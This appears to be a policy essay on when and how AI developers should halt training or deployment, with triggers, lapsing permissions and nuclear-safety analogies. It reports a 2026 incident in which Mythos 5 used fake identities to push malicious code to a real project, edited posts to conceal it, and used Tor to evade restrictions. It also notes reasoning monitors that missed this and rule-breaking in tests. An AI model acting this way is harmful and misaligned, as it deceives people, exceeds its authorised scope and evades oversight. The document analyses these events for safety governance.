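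Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of these endorsements included a condition for stopping.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid for favourable regulation. Altman had less excuse than most for waiting, since he said that OpenAI didn't need new legislation or an exemption from competition law before it acted on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both companies have since partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying some training,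 but neither has bound itself to do so again.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
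- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

A company might have to stop a model to fix it, but none of these layers sets a condition for stopping or a deadline for the fix, and no one outside the company can force it to do either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) summarizes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead and project optimism.

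The accord is therefore a revisable pledge about oversight, and it counts as a pledge to halt only on a generous reading. Better oversight would still help. Seven of the 12 developers in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero on internal audit, so an internal team of checkers would be new to many of them. The board committee resembles the monitoring board of a medical trial because it hears from auditors directly and is separate from the people running the project. A company could create a real precommitted halt by giving this committee the power to stop a run and telling it when to use that power.

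### Assessors who can look but not stop

The companies have moved fastest on bringing in outside evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the systems that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's alignment tests.

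Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and, he points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. Safety researchers made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A clear public promise shrank in two months without an emergency, which is a bad sign for promises that would be much harder to keep.

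Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because an assessor that can't say what it was prevented from seeing may make a company look safer than it is. Publicity is a real sanction, but it works slowly. In the hypothetical run, an assessor could conclude from the logs that the model had deliberately used the stolen password, and the head of training could still continue training in the morning.

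McKee (2026) sets a higher standard in *Who Can Say No?*. He says an organisation has control only if somebody can detect serious problems, challenge a decision, halt the system and undo what went wrong, and would face consequences for failing to act. The assessors are well placed to detect problems and challenge decisions. McKee would add a supervisor with authority to stop the work, and would count a stop as credible only if somebody had used or tested it. A developer could test one cheaply by halting a small training run without warning and timing how long the halt took.

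McKee also compared fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This is some encouragement for companies that act alone. But the fifty are mechanisms that lasted, and those that failed because nobody else joined would be much harder to find.

### The waiting period

In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises in the same sentence to stop if safety proves impossible. The laws he proposes would bind companies much more tightly than this promise. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's proposal that government should be able to use a well-defined administrative process to block both releases and internal training if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A named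 authority would carry out this rule, which, unlike the EU's powers, would clearly cover a model still in training.

Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A weak federal law could not then cancel a stronger halt rule in California or New York.

His most original proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter, voluntary version. Each wait is a small precommitted halt to one use of a model, and it begins when training ends, whether or not anyone has found a problem. Nearly every halt may prove unnecessary, but each disrupts little because the company can keep working with its older models.

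A timed wait also avoids the problem the bank had with its lending officers. Staff can't prevent the halt by hiding a bad test result, because the halt doesn't depend on the result. They could instead argue that a new model is not significantly more capable, or train a series of models that each improve only slightly, so a regulator would need to measure the total improvement since the last wait.

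The wait imposes only a small burden, which also limits what it can achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, since research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months. His proposal would let an agency lengthen the period substantially, so the law could in principle gain that much time, but Anthropic's own version falls far short of it.

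### China and the case for doing more

A six-month wait would face the most common objection to slowing down, that China would catch up. Amodei accepts part of this objection. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that pacing by democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian rivals. He thinks slowing down beyond that point would create a serious risk to national security.

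An agreement with China would remove the limit, but the prospects are mixed. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But a few days after the White House accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down calls for closer cooperation. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making bioweapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still.

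Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, draws the opposite conclusion from the same limit. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably essential. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

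This is a stronger halt than anything a leading company has offered, but it isn't precommitted, because it would begin now rather than wait for a trigger. It also starts with the move that did worst in the two-developer game, halting whatever the other side does. It could still succeed if the pause persuaded China that a joint halt was possible. If it didn't, the escape clause would limit the damage, but the damage would grow with the length of the talks. A country that leads by some months would lose that lead if it paused for a year before learning that its rival won't agree.

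Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model behind this estimate puts the figure slightly too low. Voluntary halts like this are far too short if the aim is to delay AI by years.

But a company can also halt to find out what a warning means. The developer in week eleven needs a month to learn whether its model deliberately used a stolen password. That month is worth having even if it barely changes when superintelligence arrives, and it is short enough to fit within a lead of several months. The objection about China is therefore much weaker against a brief investigative halt than against a general slowdown. No leading developer has yet promised even a brief halt in terms that somebody else could enforce.

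## Tests and incidents: can a trigger catch an unforeseen failure?

Even a brief halt that outsiders could enforce would need a trigger, and two recent cases show how a trigger can fail. Anthropic set a threshold for biological weapons in advance, then could not tell whether its models had crossed it. In July 2026, a model attacked a real software project in a way that no published threshold described.

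### A threshold that nobody could read

In February 2026, nine months after applying its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution against biological weapons, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it had no strong argument that the risk was low. But a model that answers questions about biology may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, and described the results as ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

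When the evidence is this unclear, the wording of the threshold decides what happens. "Stop if the model can help a novice make a weapon" would not have fired, because nobody has shown that it can. "Stop unless we can show that it can't" would have fired in May 2025 and still been in force nine months later. Anthropic in effect followed the second wording, but what it triggered was a set of safeguards that the company had nearly finished. A halt would have left the company idle for at least nine months without learning whether the danger was real.

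The people who wrote the threshold had foreseen and named a specific danger years earlier, but the company still couldn't measure it.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in which a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left the internet connected so that models could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 separate actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs and 17 of the actions.

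In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers, who approve changes to the project, and used several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

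The set-up partly explains the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the exercise couldn't be solved within its limits, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But the behaviour also appeared in runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

The institute and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October, and both judge the model's conduct seriously wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls it "a severe form of dishonesty". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. They think it accepted bad arguments that its target was simulated because those arguments allowed it to continue. For example, it treated a file of instructions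 for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files.

To test this, they restarted the run in a simulation from just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its progress. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every trial they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Five other models, two of them from OpenAI, also frequently carried out attacks that they described as harmful when asked.

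Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence didn't support this. The students who had already invested in the radar-blank plane were similarly more optimistic about its prospects. The causes may be different, but a developer that asked the model whether to halt would get the least reliable answer late in the run.

The institute then ran 100 simulated scenarios to see whether what happened in July was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of trials and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, but Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the two organisations disagree about whether training explains the improvement in newer models. Models increasingly identify situations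 as possible tests, which makes test-based triggers less reliable because models that behave well in a test may not do so outside it.

Mythos 5 had already caused similar trouble in Anthropic's own tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which a configuration mistake had left models connected to the internet. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

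When Anthropic first disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. By September it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased, and that it should not have inferred their actual beliefs from their stated ones. The head of training in week eleven faces the same two explanations, a careless test set-up or a model that gets round its limits. Both turned out to be true at Anthropic, though the company first reached the more comfortable explanation, that the set-up was careless.

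Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of behaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. But Anthropic had reported milder forms of the behaviour in earlier models. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* also lists a post from 21 July that reported cheating in all the institute's tests of hacking ability. The institute discovered the attack a week later. Both organisations knew that models sometimes broke rules to finish a task, but underestimated how far one would go.

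### Which trigger would have fired?

The developers' published conditions for halting would probably not have stopped the July test. Anthropic's thresholds concern automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons. Meta's and xAI's conditions apply only when a catastrophe is in prospect. A threshold for hacking skill, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind might apply, could have triggered a halt earlier, but the institute was running the test to measure that skill. All these policies also bind the developer, but an outside body was running the model in this test.

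Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for a series of claims about misalignment, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. An incident can weaken such a claim without triggering a halt. The European code's duty to stop when risks are unacceptable is broader, but it would have applied only if the developer had judged this risk unacceptable.

The table compares some simpler triggers.

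| Possible trigger | Would it have fired in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| The model can automate AI research or help make biological weapons | No |
| The model uses outside credentials, as in the invented training run | Perhaps, but only if the rule covered accounts the model had created itself |
| A monitor finds harmful intentions in the model's written reasoning | Probably not |
| Data leaves through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic | Yes, about three days after the activity began |
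| The model creates an account or posts anything outside the exercise | Yes, before it submitted the malicious code |

The Tor alert led to the halt. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, which the agent was using to get round network restrictions. Staff began reading the logs within minutes, found the malicious code, and stopped every run within an hour. An ordinary security trigger had caught a failure that nobody had imagined, but this depended on the model using Tor and on staff being able to work out what the alert meant. The institute also had no product to release, so stopping was easier than it would be for a developer.

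The evidence on reasoning monitors comes from Anthropic's own Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic found that its monitors of written reasoning would have missed the attack, because the model wrote that everything was simulated and the monitors therefore classified the attack as harmless. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

### Symptoms instead of causes

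The nuclear industry faced a similar problem after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The pumps that fed the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. The operators saw a gauge rising, concluded that the system was getting too full, and cut the flow. More than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak, and about half the core melted.

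The plant's emergency procedures were organised by event, so operators had to diagnose the accident before they knew which procedure to follow. The leak procedure led them to expect the gauge to fall, but because of where this leak was, the gauge rose. A wrong diagnosis therefore led to the wrong response, and such procedures offered little help with a combination of faults that their writers had not considered.

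American regulators then required plants to base their emergency procedures on symptoms. Whatever its cause, an accident can melt the core only by disrupting a few basic functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction, keeping the core covered with water and carrying away its heat. Operators check these functions in order of importance and restore any that are failing, even if they don't know why. They can still look for the cause, and many plants also keep procedures for familiar accidents. But even when operators think they understand the problem, they can't cut the emergency water until readings show that there is enough water and that it is safely below boiling point.

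For an AI agent, the equivalent symptoms are unauthorised effects on the outside world, such as creating an account, messaging a stranger or uploading a file. A rule can cover these even if nobody predicted an attack on a software project. Such a rule would have fired in July, when Mythos 5 created its first fake identity.

A trigger should also depend on what the model does, whatever reasons it gives. The relief valve's light showed the command instead of the valve's position, and Mythos 5's reasoning described a simulated target while its code went to a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

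Choosing the symptoms is hard. All eight models in the institute's scenarios frequently investigated outsiders, but most rarely or never went on to attack them, so a trigger based on investigation would fire often, even for models that seldom attack. A trigger that caught only the unsanctioned actions in July would have fired in about one run in twelve.

Symptoms also work better for reactors because engineers know which physical quantities must change before a core melts. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. A model that put subtle errors into its developer's safety research would create no accounts and contact no strangers, so none of these symptoms would appear. Symptoms are also useful only if someone can see them. At Fukushima in 2011, flooding knocked out the power to essential instruments, and operators struggled to learn how much water covered the cores. A halt rule could treat a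 lack of monitoring as a symptom. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the July test as it ran, so under such a rule the test could not have started.

### Permission that lapses

A trigger based on symptoms still can't fire until a symptom appears. A developer can instead permit work for a limited time, so that it stops unless somebody renews the permission with evidence. Any unexplained event would also end the permission early. In the invented training run, the 3 trials out of 200 would stop the run until somebody explained them, even if no trigger mentioned passwords.

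*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using AI agents more widely inside the company. That review happens once, at the start, whereas a permission that expires would require further reviews.

The July test relied on a permission for internet access that had never lapsed. UK AISI had judged that access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits it did not revisit the judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now requires an active justification for internet access. If the permission had expired with each new model, somebody would have had to justify connecting Mythos 5 to the internet. They might still have approved it, since the institute did not expect a model to act against real people, but they would have had a reason to ask who was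 monitoring the test.

A shorter time limit would have helped more. If permission to run had lapsed every 24 hours, somebody would have had to check the logs by 26 July instead of 28 July. The checker would have found the model describing the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise, so the rule would need to define what counts as an explanation, and the model's own account should not be enough. The people who designed the exercise knew which targets were theirs, so they could probably have determined within minutes whether the maintainer was one of them.

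A sensitive rule can be worthwhile even if most of its warnings are false, as long as each warning can be checked quickly. In the break-even example, a halt that caused a loss of 5 units was worthwhile if more than one warning in 20 was real. If that halt lasted a month, and the loss is proportional to the length of the halt, a two-day halt causes a loss of a third of a unit and is worthwhile if more than one warning in 300 is real.

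But two days would not have been enough to answer the question about biological weapons. When evidence stays ambiguous for nine months, a permission that lapses either stops the work indefinitely or becomes a formality. One compromise is to renew only part of the permission, for example by letting training continue without internet access or allowing release only with stronger safeguards. Anthropic took roughly the second approach in May 2025.

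People may also renew a permission out of habit. Someone who checks the logs daily and almost never finds anything will be tempted to stop reading them closely, and a manager who wants the run to finish won't object. The developer could occasionally plant a suspicious event to see whether the checker notices.

### False halts, essential services and new failures

Anthropic's search for past incidents suggests how many false alarms a crude trigger could produce. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged records and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. If every flag had halted work, there would have been more than two million halts for each serious incident. A second automatic check before any halt could make such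 a trigger usable, but the search does not show how many new incidents that check would miss.

Forkast reports that Representative Ted Lieu cited the institute's findings as a reason to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which he sponsors with Representative Nathaniel Moran. But halting a model that people depend on is riskier than stopping a test. The July halt disrupted little beyond the institute's own work. If a hospital used a model to decide which emergency patients to see first, a halt triggered by an unexplained event at another customer could suddenly leave the hospital without that help. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, so its operators plan for a safe state as well as a stop. AI developers would need similar plans before a default halt could apply to services like this one.

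The previous model is not always a good safe state, though it is an obvious choice. By the institute's figures, replacing Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 would have raised the rate of attempted attacks from 0.3 per cent to 60 per cent. The developer would have to test the replacement for the failure that caused the halt, but may not yet understand that failure. Until somebody tries such replacements in practice, we can only guess how much a false halt would disrupt essential services.

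People using their discretion also have trouble with new failures. At Three Mile Island, trained operators used their judgment to cut the flow from pumps that had started correctly. The institute's staff had full discretion to disconnect Mythos 5 from the internet, but for three days they didn't know there was any reason to. But the maintainer refused the malicious code without a rule about AI agents with fake identities, and the staff quickly understood the Tor alert once they had it. In July, people judged the danger well when something drew their attention to it, and even a crude trigger can do that.

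Anthropic nearly prevented the attack with a discretionary pause. According to Forkast, the company paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days before the activity at the institute began, but the institute's tests of the same model went ahead. A rule that extended one tester's halt to everyone testing that model could have prevented the attack, even though nobody had predicted it.
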